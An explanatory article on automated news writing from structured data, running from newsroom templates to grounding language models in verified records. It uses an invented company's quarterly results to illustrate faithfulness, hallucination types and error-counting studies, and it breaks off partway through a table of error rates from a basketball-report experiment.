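# Grounding AI-written news in structured data and templates, and its limits for causes and predictions

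## How news is written from data

In automated journalism, software writes news reports from data, with little or no human writing in each report. It suits structured data, which *Automation in the Newsroom*, a 2015 Nieman Reports feature, describes as "predictably organized information", the kind found in a spreadsheet, a database or a filled-out form. Examples include a company's quarterly results, a league table and a week of petrol prices. Researchers use the term "data-to-text generation" for turning such data into prose. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this task from related ones, such as summarising text, by its non-linguistic input, such as a table of numbers.

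For roughly a decade, newsrooms wrote news from data using templates, which are fixed wording with slots that software fills in. Since late 2022, many have adopted large language models, which can write about almost anything but also make statements that contradict their source or have no support in it. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Grounding refers to methods that tie what a model writes to a specified source.

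### One record and two sentences

Norfield Tools is an invented company with invented figures. It will serve as the worked example throughout.

| Field | Third quarter 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $412.0m | $448.0m |
| Net profit | $20.6m | $31.4m |
| Profit margin | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Company forecast for next-quarter revenue | $400m to $420m | |
| Share price, next day | down 6% | |

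A table like this is a data record, the set of named fields and values that a report should be based on. Some of it is redundant, such as the margin, which is net profit divided by revenue. It also leaves out some obvious facts, such as the percentage fall in revenue, which anyone can calculate (36.0 / 448.0 = 8.0%).

A template for the first sentence of a report might look like this, where "abs" drops the minus sign from a negative number:

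```
{company} reported {quarter} revenue of ${revenue}m,
{if change > 1: "up {abs(change)}% from"}
{else if change < -1: "down {abs(change)}% from"}
{else: "little changed from"}
${revenue_year_ago}m a year earlier.
```

With the Norfield figures in the slots, the result is:

> Norfield Tools reported third-quarter revenue of $412.0m, down 8.0% from $448.0m a year earlier.

A language model with the same record in its prompt, and a request for something livelier, might produce this instead:

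> Norfield Tools' revenue fell 8% to $412m in the third quarter as cautious customers held back on spending, sending its shares sharply lower.

The numbers are correct, but the record contains nothing about cautious customers, and "stumbled" is a judgement. The record includes the fall in the shares the next day but no reason for it. What counts as support for a sentence needs its own definition. The second sentence is also better written, which is a large part of the difficulty.

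### The classical steps

Long before language models, people who built data-to-text systems had a standard account of the work. Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale set it out in 1997 as a pipeline of document planning, microplanning and surface realisation, and Reiter later put a step for interpreting raw data in front. Sivaprasad, Sundararajan and Howcroft (2026), in *RAG as a collapsed NLG pipeline*, illustrate the stages with SumTime, a rule-based program that wrote marine weather forecasts for offshore operations. ("NLG" is natural language generation, the wider field.)

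The first step, interpretation, turns readings into meaningful units. For Norfield, it derives "revenue fell 8.0%" and "profit fell by about a third" from four figures.

Next, the system selects what to report. A weather model outputs wind speed and direction at each time step, which is far more data than sailors want to read. SumTime grouped adjacent readings into segments and kept the wind states and changes of direction that mattered meteorologically. An earnings program has to make the same sort of choice, such as whether to include Norfield's margin.

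The system then puts the chosen facts in order. SumTime used a forecast structure recommended by Weathernews UK, which lists events in order of time. Reiter and Dale group choosing and ordering facts under document planning.

The system works on wording only after these steps. In microplanning, it picks the words, chooses how to refer to things and merges facts into shared sentences. In surface realisation, it handles grammar and punctuation. SumTime had rules for when to describe wind as "backing" (shifting anticlockwise) or "veering" (clockwise), and for turning a time step into a phrase such as "by midnight". A typical output began "S 16–21 backing SSE 21–26 by mid afternoon". The rules came from a corpus of real forecasts, consultations with experts, and sessions in which forecasters thought aloud as they worked.

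That is a great deal of labour for one kind of forecast, but it lets programmers trace every decision to a specific part of the program. If the program prints "veering" when the wind backed, they can find the faulty rule.

### Newsrooms and their templates

The best-documented newsroom case is the Associated Press (AP), which began automating its reports on company earnings in July 2014. In *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an AP announcement from early 2015, White put the output at more than 3,000 stories a quarter, ten times what the staff had produced by hand. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research read the filings and press releases and built a feed of the numbers AP wanted. Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights, assembled the stories. Before automation, AP aimed to publish 130 words within 15 to 20 minutes of a press release. Wordsmith could produce up to 500 words in as little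 as a minute.

Nieman Reports annotated one of these stories, on a quarterly loss of $895 million at the delivery company FedEx, and the notes show how much editorial judgement went in beforehand. AP set the vocabulary, and the program selected verbs partly at random so that the stories would not all sound alike, with "misses" more likely than "falls short of". Journalists had to specify how big a gap between earnings and analysts' expectations counted as large or small. Those ranges determined the story's wording and structure, including whether a miss belonged in the headline.

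The FedEx story also shows a limit of the method. An AP reporter, David Koenig, covered the same results and attributed the drop in revenue to lower fuel surcharges, a strong dollar and a change in pension accounting. AP could not get such details into structured form quickly enough, so Wordsmith's version gave no explanation, and its template had no way to invent one.

AP's editors said the automated stories had fewer errors than the handwritten ones, though they declined to give exact figures. By the autumn of 2015 they had traced only two published errors to the algorithm. Most of the rest came from bad input. When Netflix split its stock seven to one, for example, the data feed did not reflect the split. Wordsmith's story matched the data but wrongly reported a 71% fall in the share price and a miss on earnings per share.

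Other newsrooms applied the method where the data were regular enough. The investigative outlet ProPublica worked with the company Narrative Science to generate a profile for each of 52,000 schools. Most of the first drafts had errors, usually a figure in the wrong place. *On Controlled Change* (2025) describes a *Washington Post* bot that posted results from the 2016 Olympics. In Britain, RADAR, a joint venture of the Press Association and a data-journalism start-up, published 200,000 local stories in its first fourteen months, and the BBC automated reports on the 2019 local elections. Both British examples come from *NLG in the newsroom* (2019), published by Arria, which sold both organisations their software and so had a commercial interest in presenting the projects favourably.

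In OpenNews' *Choose Your Own Mad Libs*, Mike Stucka, formerly national data solutions editor at the newspaper group Gannett, gives a working template for stories about weekly petrol prices. Prices are "leaping" after a rise of more than 8 cents, "rising" after one of more than 1.2 cents, "flat" after a change of no more than about 1.2 cents either way, "falling" after a larger drop of up to 8 cents, and "plummeting" beyond that. Stucka wants journalists to set these thresholds. Once the system was set up, one command wrote hundreds of stories in three minutes. Setting it up meant handling differences such as "one death" and "1,234 cases", missing counts, negative numbers where none should be, and many similar problems.

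A template is worth building only when the same kind of story recurs many times, and most news does not recur. *Incorporation of journalistic approaches into algorithm design (2025)* gives this as the reason automated writing stayed in niches such as sport until large language models arrived. Templates also produced dull stories. AP kept its stories simple to keep them accurate, and Nieman Reports called the result "somewhat lifeless". A language model can write smoothly about any subject without a template.

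Newsrooms have used AI mostly to save effort. In 2026 Djordje Padejski catalogued 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Summarising, drafting, transcription, translation and workflow automation dominate the list, according to the Cronkite School's *A Field Report*.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran an AI-text detector over 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector flagged about 9% as wholly or partly AI-generated, with the highest rates in weather coverage and far more in small papers than in large ones. The researchers then checked 200 articles by hand. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the 100 articles the detector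 had labelled AI-generated and in 5 of the 100 it had labelled human-written. The two groups may well differ in subject and in quality of editing. The researchers also could not establish what material, if any, the models had to work from, so the results describe AI-assisted news as published in mid-2025 and do not measure the accuracy of any grounding method.

### How a language model produces a sentence

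A language model is a very large set of numerical parameters, with no equivalent of AP's list of approved verbs or the Zacks feed. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the text is finished. Training adjusts the parameters on an enormous body of writing so that the model gives high probabilities to continuations resembling that writing.

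With the Norfield record in the prompt, "$412.0m" becomes a very likely continuation of "revenue of". But "revenue fell 8% as" has many likely continuations, because weak demand, a strong dollar and lost contracts are all common explanations in earnings reports.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, and that some would arise even if the training text contained no falsehoods. They consider the word-by-word procedure statistically unimportant, since people also speak one word at a time. Their proof compares writing with the easier yes-or-no task of judging whether a statement is valid. They show that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on that task, minus correction terms that are small when the model is well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber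 right ones.

A model seldom makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that let it tell valid from invalid, but birthdays follow no pattern. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. For arbitrary facts like this, they derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model with only that training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A small company's quarterly profit is presumably the same kind of fact.

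Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it doing this. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests work against them. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then guessing always pays. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

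$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is not inevitable. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and a news template works in nearly the same way. The paper's result about birthdays, which a model has to recall from training, does not carry over directly to a model that has the record in its prompt. Copying $412.0m from a prompt is much easier than recalling it, but getting the words around the number right is harder than copying it.

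### What retrieval adds

When a story covers one known company, an editor can paste the right facts into the prompt. For anything larger, the common solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts a collection of documents into lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent their meaning, and does the same with each question. It then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and puts them in the prompt for the model to write from. The facts can then be newer than the model's training, and an editor can see which passages were used in the prompt.

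Sivaprasad and colleagues argue that RAG collapses the old pipeline and partly rebuilds it. Retrieval and ranking select the content. The prompt, which specifies what to cover and in what register, does some of the planning and some of the wording. The model does the surface realisation. But the stages are no longer separate. A prompt's effect depends on the model that receives it, and the model keeps selecting content while it writes, so nobody can test the wording stage by itself the way SumTime's builders could.

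Their comparison also shows where RAG systems can fail. SumTime used fixed rules to choose content for one known purpose. A retrieval system encodes its documents before it receives a question, and it may return the nearest passage even when none answers the question, because closeness in meaning does not guarantee factual fit. The retrieved passage may also conflict with what the language model learned in training. A classical realiser received verified, structured input, whereas the language model in a RAG system has no built-in way to reject a passage that is wrong. Sivaprasad and colleagues say that their analysis is conceptual and that they have not tested it by experiment.

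Suppose the index holds Norfield's third-quarter results for last year but not yet for this year. A search for the company's third-quarter revenue will return last year's document, because the company, quarter and subject all match. The model may then report last year's revenue of $448.0m as this year's and cite that document as its source.

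## What it means for a sentence to be supported by data

A data record supports a sentence if the sentence is true in every situation consistent with the record. A situation is a complete way things could have been, including everything the record leaves out. The Norfield table lists revenue of $448.0m a year ago and $412.0m now, so revenue fell in every situation that fits the table. In some of these situations customers grew cautious, and in others a warehouse flooded and Norfield could not ship its tools. The table would look the same either way, so it does not support the clause about cautious customers, even if customers were cautious.

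Bare numbers support almost nothing by themselves. A reader also needs arithmetic, the meaning of "fell", and conventions such as "m" for million. With *R* for the record, *K* for this background knowledge and *s* for the sentence, the definition in logical notation is

$$R, K \models s$$

where the symbol ⊨ means that *s* holds in every situation in which *R* and *K* both hold.

Whether the data support a sentence can depend on what goes into *K*. In *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, a work in progress, Onderková and Dušek look for background premises that people use without noticing. They took human-written statements about tables from a standard test collection, had a language model translate each one into a logical query, and ran the query against the table. About 80% of the statements passed. One that failed was that the racing driver Felice Bonetto drove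 two different cars. The table lists a Maserati and two variants of the Alfa Romeo 159, so the statement holds only if the two variants count as one car. Of 20 failures that the researchers examined by hand, ten came from badly built queries, six from wrong entries in the statements, and only four from real missing assumptions, such as that years BCE count backwards.

### Contradictions and additions

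A sentence can lack support because it contradicts the record, as "Norfield's revenue rose to $412.0m" does, or because it adds something the record leaves open, as the claim about cautious customers does. Ji and colleagues call a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and an addition an extrinsic one. Their example of a contradiction is a sports report that gives a team's wins and losses as 18-4 when the data list five losses. An editor can correct a contradiction from the data but has to cut an addition or find another source for it.

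This division is too coarse for van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, who proposes asking whether the text follows from the data and also whether the data follow from the text. If the record held only Norfield's two revenue figures, the possible answers would look like this:

| Relation between text and data | Example |
|---|---|
| Each follows from the other (a match) | Revenue was $412.0m, against $448.0m a year earlier. |
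| Only the text follows from the data (too weak) | Revenue fell. |
| Only the data follow from the text (too strong) | Revenue fell from $448.0m to $412.0m as cautious customers held back. |
| Neither follows, but both could be true (independent) | Customers were cautious. |
| They cannot both be true (contradiction) | Revenue rose. |

Van Deemter also distinguishes texts that are empty ("x is Italian or not") and texts that contradict themselves ("a veggie steak restaurant"). The scheme does not account for quantity or topic, so "The cat is on the mat" would be in the same row as "Customers were cautious".

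A news report should leave out most of its data, so a text that is "too weak" because it omits data is often a good one. Van Deemter accepts that only the requirement that the text follow from the data carries over unchanged to summaries. A sentence is supported by data if it meets this requirement.

Eduardo Calò, Saad Mahamood, Albert Gatt and van Deemter published an experiment with this logic-based approach in 2026, using both people and language models as annotators. Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (2026), describes the first use of such a framework on real data-to-text domains and calls it feasible, "but not straightforward". Human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain. They misapplied categories that are clearly defined, presumably in part because of unstated background and vague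 wording. Language models showed enough potential that Calò thinks they could annotate at scale.

### A faithful sentence can be false

Under this definition, a sentence can be faithful even if the record is wrong. Suppose Norfield's accounts show that revenue fell from $448.0m to $421.0m, but somebody swapped two digits and entered $412.0m in the table. "Revenue fell 8.0%" is then faithful, because it follows from the table, but false, because the real fall was 6.0% (27.0 / 448.0). A model that somehow wrote "6.0%" would be unfaithful but correct. AP's story about Netflix's share price was also faithful but false, because the feed it was written from had missed the stock split.

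A faithful sentence is true if the record and the background knowledge that support it are both true. Any remaining risk of error is in the data, where people can at least look for it.

Some researchers define a hallucination relative to the source data and others relative to the real world, according to *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025), a survey of human evaluations. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) check sentences against the real world. In their hypothetical example, the data list a basketball match as a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but don't name the city. "The game took place in Memphis" is very probably true, but the league stages a few home games elsewhere. An annotator who checks against the data must always mark the sentence as an error, while one who checks against the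 real world marks it only in the rare case where the game was played somewhere else.

Thomson and Reiter think checking sentences against the world, rather than against the input data, is closer to what users want. It is also easier for annotators who know the sport, since they can rely on memory and ordinary websites. However, it lets lucky guesses pass. One system they examined named the Phoenix Suns' next opponent although it had no information about the next game. The guess was wrong, but if it had been right, they would not have counted it as an error. A newsroom should be stricter, because the same program will guess again. Two published error rates may also not be comparable, even for the same text, if one was measured against the world and the other against the data.

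A sentence can be faithful and true and still leave readers believing something false. "Norfield expects revenue of as much as $420m next quarter, up from $412.0m" follows from the table but omits the low end of the forecast, $400m. Thomson and Reiter give the example of a match report in which Marc Gasol leads the Grizzlies with 18 points, followed by "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, would count any statement that leads readers to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. That standard is reasonable for an editor but hard for software to apply, because it depends on what readers infer as well as on the text and the data.

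### How far the record goes

Sentences about the same record differ in how much they need besides it.

| What the sentence does | Example | What it needs beyond the record |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Revenue was $412.0m. | The meaning of the field |
| Calculates | Revenue fell 8.0%. | Arithmetic |
| Characterises | Revenue fell sharply. | A threshold for "sharply" |
| Explains | Revenue fell because customers held back. | Evidence of a cause |
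| Predicts | Revenue will fall again next quarter. | Evidence about the future |

The record settles what a writer can copy or calculate. It stops settling the matter at characterising.

Errors can also arise in calculation. Norfield's profit margin fell from 7.0% to 5.0%, a drop of two percentage points, or 28.6% of the old margin, so "the margin fell 2%" is wrong either way. Rounding can cause subtler errors. If the two revenue figures are rounded to the nearest $0.1m, the exact fall could be anywhere from 8.01% to 8.06%, and the top of that range rounds to 8.1%. Strictly, the table supports "about 8%", or "8.0% on the reported figures". Few editors would insist on this distinction, but a program that compares decimals might enforce it.

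Using only what is in the table does not guarantee a correct calculation. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, asked four open models to write 20 statements about each of 100 invented tables, using words such as "all", "some" and "most". These words have exact conditions. "Most *R* are *S*" is true when

$$|R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|,$$

that is, when more than half of the things that are *R* are also *S*. For "most of Norfield's figures fell", *R* would be the three figures with a year-earlier value, and *S* the figures that fell. All three did, so the sentence is true (and "all" would be more informative).

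The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, referred to nothing outside the tables, yet only 48.7% of its statements were accurate. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 93.8%. Each model also wrote the code that checked its statements. When people checked a sample, they disagreed with the code in 211 cases. In 172 of those, the code had rejected a statement that people judged true, so the real accuracy was probably somewhat higher. None of the four was a leading model by the time of the study, and the tables had only 15 rows each.

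Characterising is harder because words like "sharp" have no agreed threshold. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22°C. Reiter gives the example of a tourist attraction described as "close" when it is 10 km away. The definition of support can cover such words by considering every threshold a competent reader might reasonably use. The record supports "a sharp fall" if the phrase is true on all of those thresholds, contradicts it if the phrase is false on all of them, and otherwise leaves the question open. A 40% fall in revenue is sharp by almost anyone's standard, and a 0.5% fall is not. Norfield's 8.0% is in between, since one reader might set the threshold at 5% and another at 10%.

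A newsroom can settle whether the data support a word like "plummeting" by fixing a threshold in advance, as the petrol-price template did when it reserved the word for drops of more than 8 cents. An editor still chooses the threshold, though, and readers never see it. Written definitions may not produce agreement even among people working on the same project. Thomson and Reiter's annotators disagreed over whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" means two players or three, so the researchers tried giving them a glossary. This did not always work, because annotators who thought they already knew the word might not look it up.

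No threshold can show whether an explanation is correct. The flooded warehouse and the cautious customers would produce the same table, even with more decimal places. If the record includes the chief executive's statement that demand was weak, it supports "the chief executive blamed weak demand", which only repeats the record, but not "weak demand cut revenue". The order of events does not establish a cause either. Norfield's shares fell the day after the results, but that does not show that the results caused the fall.

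Predictions have a similar structure. The table supports "Norfield forecasts revenue of $400m to $420m" and, by calculation, "the midpoint of the forecast is $2.0m below this quarter's revenue". It does not support "revenue will be about $410m", because a large order next week could change revenue without changing anything in the table. An explanation concerns something that has already happened, but nobody can check a prediction against the outcome on the day the story appears.

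### Hail that was not in the table

A Spanish weather forecast shows how an expert can reasonably accept a sentence that doesn't meet the definition. In *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) trained a neural model on ten years of forecasts from Galicia's official weather agency. Each forecast had a table giving the state of the sky in 32 zones for the morning, afternoon and night. For one day of rain across the region, the model wrote of showers "accompanied by hail", though none of the table's 96 cells contained hail. The meteorologist on the project still rated the text acceptable, explaining that when the whole region is rainy "there is a chance for occasional hail in some locations".

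The table alone does not support the text. The meteorologist added a premise about rain and hail, which belongs in *K*. With that premise, the record supports "hail is possible in places", which is weaker than what the model wrote. A checker should care about the difference, even if it might not matter to a reader planning to leave a car outside.

The hail could also be called a contradiction, because "hail" was one of the 20 values that a forecaster could enter in a cell. If forecasters enter all the weather they expect, a table without hail means that they expected none. If the table is only a rough summary, they may still have expected it. Other records differ in the same way. When a match is missing from a full list of results, the teams did not play. But Norfield's table has no field for causes, so the absence of a cause does not mean that revenue fell for no reason. Whoever builds a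 record has to state which fields are complete, because software cannot infer this from a blank.

An automatic detector found 46 hallucinations like the hail in the 272 test forecasts, and the meteorologist considered 12 acceptable. For four of those 12, the human-written forecast for the same day also mentioned weather absent from the table, so the model may have learned this from its training texts. The proportions are rough because the detector matched only exact terms and only one expert did the rating. The detector also flagged omissions in 160 of the forecasts, but the meteorologist found many of these harmless and sometimes preferred the shorter text.

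It would be sensible to write down the meteorologist's rule as a premise for counting the hail as supported by the data. Another forecaster could dispute the rule, and a program could apply it the same way every time.

### Counting the errors

Thomson and Reiter's protocol is the usual starting point for counting errors in texts written from data. Three annotators read each text separately, mark all the wrong words or passages, categorize each error and supply a correction. The researchers then merge the three sets by majority. In their own trial, they recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. To qualify, candidates had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test text. Of the 18 people who attempted the test, ten made no effort and four failed. Three of the four who passed did the job.

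They marked 21 basketball reports from three neural systems that predate today's language models, and found 418 errors.

| Category | What it covers | Errors | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A wrong figure, in digits or words | 184 | 124 |
| Name | A wrong person, place, team or weekday | 105 | 75 |
| Word | Any other wrong word, such as "out-scored" for a team that trailed | 80 | 29 |
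| Context | Wording that leads readers to a false inference | 19 | 7 |
| Not checkable | Claims that nobody can check, or that take too long to check | 6 | 1 |
| Other | Anything else | 3 | 1 |
| No majority | The annotators chose different categories | 21 | 0 |

The reports averaged 289 words, so 418 errors is about 20 per report, or 6.9 per 100 words. The rate per 100 words is better for comparing texts of different lengths, for instance when researchers give a model the same data in several formats. Thomson and Reiter thought a publishable sports story would have to average fewer than one error, preferably about 0.1.

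The annotators' agreement on the type of error was good overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But they were unanimous on about two-thirds of the number errors and only just over a third of the word errors. We would expect this difference if copied values are easier to judge than characterisations, but that is not the whole explanation. Most disagreements arose when one annotator left an error unmarked, and Thomson and Reiter think that this annotator had usually just missed it.

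Even careful annotators can count the same mistake differently. If a report credits Lou Williams with another player's 30 points and six rebounds, it contains either two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Under the protocol, annotators choose the reading with fewer errors. The errors in the language model's sentence about Norfield are also hard to count. The claim that customers were cautious is unsupported, and so is "sending its shares sharply lower", which presents the results as the cause of the fall. "Sharply" might be a third error. The sentence has 23 words, so two errors make 8.7 per 100 words and three make 13.0. Over a whole set of articles, such choices can shift a result noticeably.

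Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. Reiter compares a medical summary that wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting with one that wrongly reports that the patient's wife was. Only the first error is likely to affect treatment. A system that makes more errors can therefore be better if fewer of them are harmful. In an earnings report, for example, a wrong profit figure does far more harm than a wrong weekday.

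Checking one 300-word story this way cost about $30 and took half an hour of a researcher's time, so there is demand for a cheaper method. *Generation Challenges* (2021) reports a competition to find one. The organisers annotated 90 basketball reports by the same procedure, gave the entrants 60 and kept 30 for testing. Thomson and Reiter had already tried one automatic method, which developers had been using to report accuracy above 90%. It extracts facts from a text and looks them up in the data. It caught 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and could not detect errors in the other categories.

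Language models can now mark errors in text too. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had several models do the work of human annotators, marking the exact words at fault (the "span") and labelling the problem. The tasks included finding errors in texts written from data. The models cost much less than people, but their agreement with human annotators was only moderate. When the researchers examined individual marks, they judged 49.5% of the models' marks and 45.3% of the human ones to be correct.

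The two figures are close, and both are poor. If more than half of the human marks are wrong, then agreement or disagreement with a human does not show whether an LLM judge is right. This is a strong argument for using several annotators, whether people or models, and taking the majority.

LLM judges can also err consistently in one direction. Averaging over many texts does not remove this bias, which can make a method look more effective than it is. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, compared ways of checking short hotel descriptions against their source data. They found that LLM judges tended to "severely under- or over-annotate" errors, while a simple measure of word overlap between description and source tracked human judgements surprisingly well.

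## Putting verified data in front of the model

The simplest way to ground a report is to put the record in the prompt and tell the model to use nothing else. Most of the work comes before the model writes anything. For the Norfield story, it might go like this:

1. Obtain the record from the company's results statement or a data provider, and store the source and date of each figure.
2. Validate it by looking for missing values, impossible dates, wrong units and figures that do not fit together.
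3. Calculate every total, change and percentage that the story might need, using ordinary code.
4. Select the fields that this story needs and drop the rest.
5. Format them with clear names and one fact to a field.
6. Instruct the model to write from these fields alone.

The resulting prompt could be as short as this:

```
company: Norfield Tools
period: third quarter 2026 (July to September)
source: company results statement, 29 October 2026
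revenue: $412.0m
revenue a year earlier: $448.0m
change in revenue: -8.0%
net profit: $20.6m
net profit a year earlier: $31.4m
change in net profit: -34.4%
profit margin: 5.0%
change in profit margin: -2.0 percentage points
company forecast for next-quarter revenue: $400m to $420m

Write a news report of about 120 words. Use only the facts above.
Copy figures as given and do not calculate new ones.
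If something is missing, leave it out.
```

This story goes out on the day of the results, so the prompt omits the next day's fall in the share price, and the model doesn't have to explain it. The model could still add the cautious customers, because only the instructions at the end of the prompt discourage it. AP produced its earnings stories in much the same way until the last step, when Wordsmith filled in a template.

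### What "verified" can mean

A figure can match its source exactly and still be out of date, in the wrong unit, or defined in a way readers would not expect. Each of these problems needs its own check.

A program can compare figures with each other as well as with the source. Norfield's profit and revenue, for example, give a margin of 5.0% (20.6 / 412.0), which matches the record. Suppose again that the real revenue was $421.0m and somebody swapped two digits. The margin in the company's statement would then be 4.9%, but the program would calculate 5.0% from the mistyped figure and could hold the story. This works only if the recorded margin came from the company, because a margin that software had calculated from the mistyped revenue would match.

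In a well-known failure, the *Los Angeles Times* reported an old earthquake as new. The newspaper used a program called Quakebot to turn alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS) into stories. According to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017), a seismologist told the USGS that its database had the wrong location for an earthquake that struck Santa Barbara in 1925. Researchers at Caltech corrected the record, and on 21 June 2017 the notification system sent out an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Los Angeles. The newspaper soon retracted Quakebot's story and explained on Twitter that "The USGS alert was incorrect", according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*.

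Quakebot's story matched the alert but was false, like AP's story about Netflix, and better writing would not have helped. The alert was dated 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. The BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* reported that this was why few other news organisations reacted to it. A rule that held back any alert dated in the future, or more than about an hour in the past, would have stopped the story even if the alert had given the correct year.

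An official record may still be unverified, even when it comes from the USGS, which is about as authoritative a source on earthquakes as a newsroom can find. According to CBS News, the agency's automated alerts carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them, and false alarms are fairly common, though rarely for such large earthquakes. Waiting for a seismologist would lose most of the speed that makes an automatic earthquake story useful, so a newsroom that wants that speed has to rely on checks that run in seconds.

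Missing units are harder to notice. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, found that language models tended to guess the unit when a record didn't give one. The guess was usually right for temperatures, but a wind speed could be in kilometres per hour or metres per second, so they added the unit to every field where it mattered. People make the same kind of mistake. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, analysed newspaper corrections for the Japanese publisher Nikkei and found unit errors common enough to form their own category.

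Definitions probably take the most work, because often nobody has written them down. Norfield's "net profit", for example, may or may not include a one-off gain from selling a factory. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, measured how much written definitions help. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 100 questions about a retail company's database. Each model had to write a database query, and another model compared the result with a reference answer. The models saw only the list of tables and columns in one condition, and in the other they also saw an analyst's short explanation of what the terms meant and how the company calculated its measures.

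The three models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% of the 99 usable questions correctly without the document, and between 67.7% and 68.7% with it. The differences between the models were not statistically significant in either condition, so the document mattered much more than the choice of model.

A business reporter would recognize these errors. One table recorded the stock in each shop every day, and models often added the daily figures together, which made the inventory about 1,000 times too large. By convention, "sales" meant online sales, but the table names didn't show this. When asked about the last quarter, models counted back from today's date, but the data ended in 2009, so their queries returned nothing.

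Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, a company that sells "semantic layers", the industry's name for such sets of definitions. The judging model was also one of the three models under test. That should matter less for the comparison between conditions, since the same judge marked both, and the task was querying a database rather than writing prose. Even with the definitions, nearly a third of the answers were wrong. For figures that a newsroom needs every quarter, it is safer for a programmer to write the query once and test it. Some semantic layers do this by having software build the query from coded definitions and return an error when a request uses an undefined measure.

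### Calculating in code

The same reasoning applies to arithmetic. Once a programmer has tested a line of code that calculates a percentage change, it will give the right answer for every company. A model may get the calculation right for Norfield and wrong for the next company, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording which answer was wrong.

Some evidence suggests that code is also better at simply reading data. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper about tools for analysing software, cites work on JSON, a text format that labels each value with a name and can nest groups of values inside one another. In that work, models did 3–50% better when they wrote code to extract the data than when they inspected it directly. The range is very wide and the figure is second-hand, but the case for code is stronger in a newsroom, because a person can write and test the code in advance.

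The code has to cope with more than the ordinary case. The usual formula for a percentage change is

$$\frac{\text{new} - \text{old}}{\text{old}} \times 100,$$

which gives −8.0% for Norfield's revenue. For a company that went from a loss of $5m to a profit of $10m it gives −300%, which is nonsense. The program should leave the percentage out in such cases and supply "returned to profit" as a field of its own. It also has to anticipate comparisons that a writer might want. If a story could call the fall "the largest since 2020", somebody has to store the earlier quarters and have the code compare them, since the model cannot find this in a table with two columns.

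### Thirty basketball games

The most detailed test of how data preparation affects errors uses basketball games. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) had two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, write a report of about 450 words on each of 30 NBA games. The games were a balanced mix of close and one-sided ones. All were played in December 2024 and January 2025, after both models had been released, so the models could not have learned the results in training.

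For each game, the models received a log of more than 450 plays in three versions. The first, unstructured version kept the original wording, such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft". The second was a table with one play per row and separate columns for the player, team, action, outcome, distance, points and score. The third held the same fields as JSON, with each field's name next to its value.

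With two models, three versions and 30 games, there were 180 reports. One of the researchers marked 3,312 errors by hand across all of them, using a variant of Thomson and Reiter's protocol.

| Version of the data | Length in tokens | Llama: errors per 100 words | Qwen: errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Rows | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000 to 80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

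Both models made fewer errors with rows than with the unstructured log, and fewer still with JSON. All these differences were statistically significant. The two models differed significantly from each other only on the unstructured log.

The remaining errors are still far too many for publication. At just over two errors per 100 words, a 450-word report has nearly ten, and Thomson and Reiter wanted fewer than one per story.

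The models also made different kinds of error. These are the rates per 100 words across all three versions:

| Type of error | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| Wrong description of what happened | 1.35 | 1.25 |
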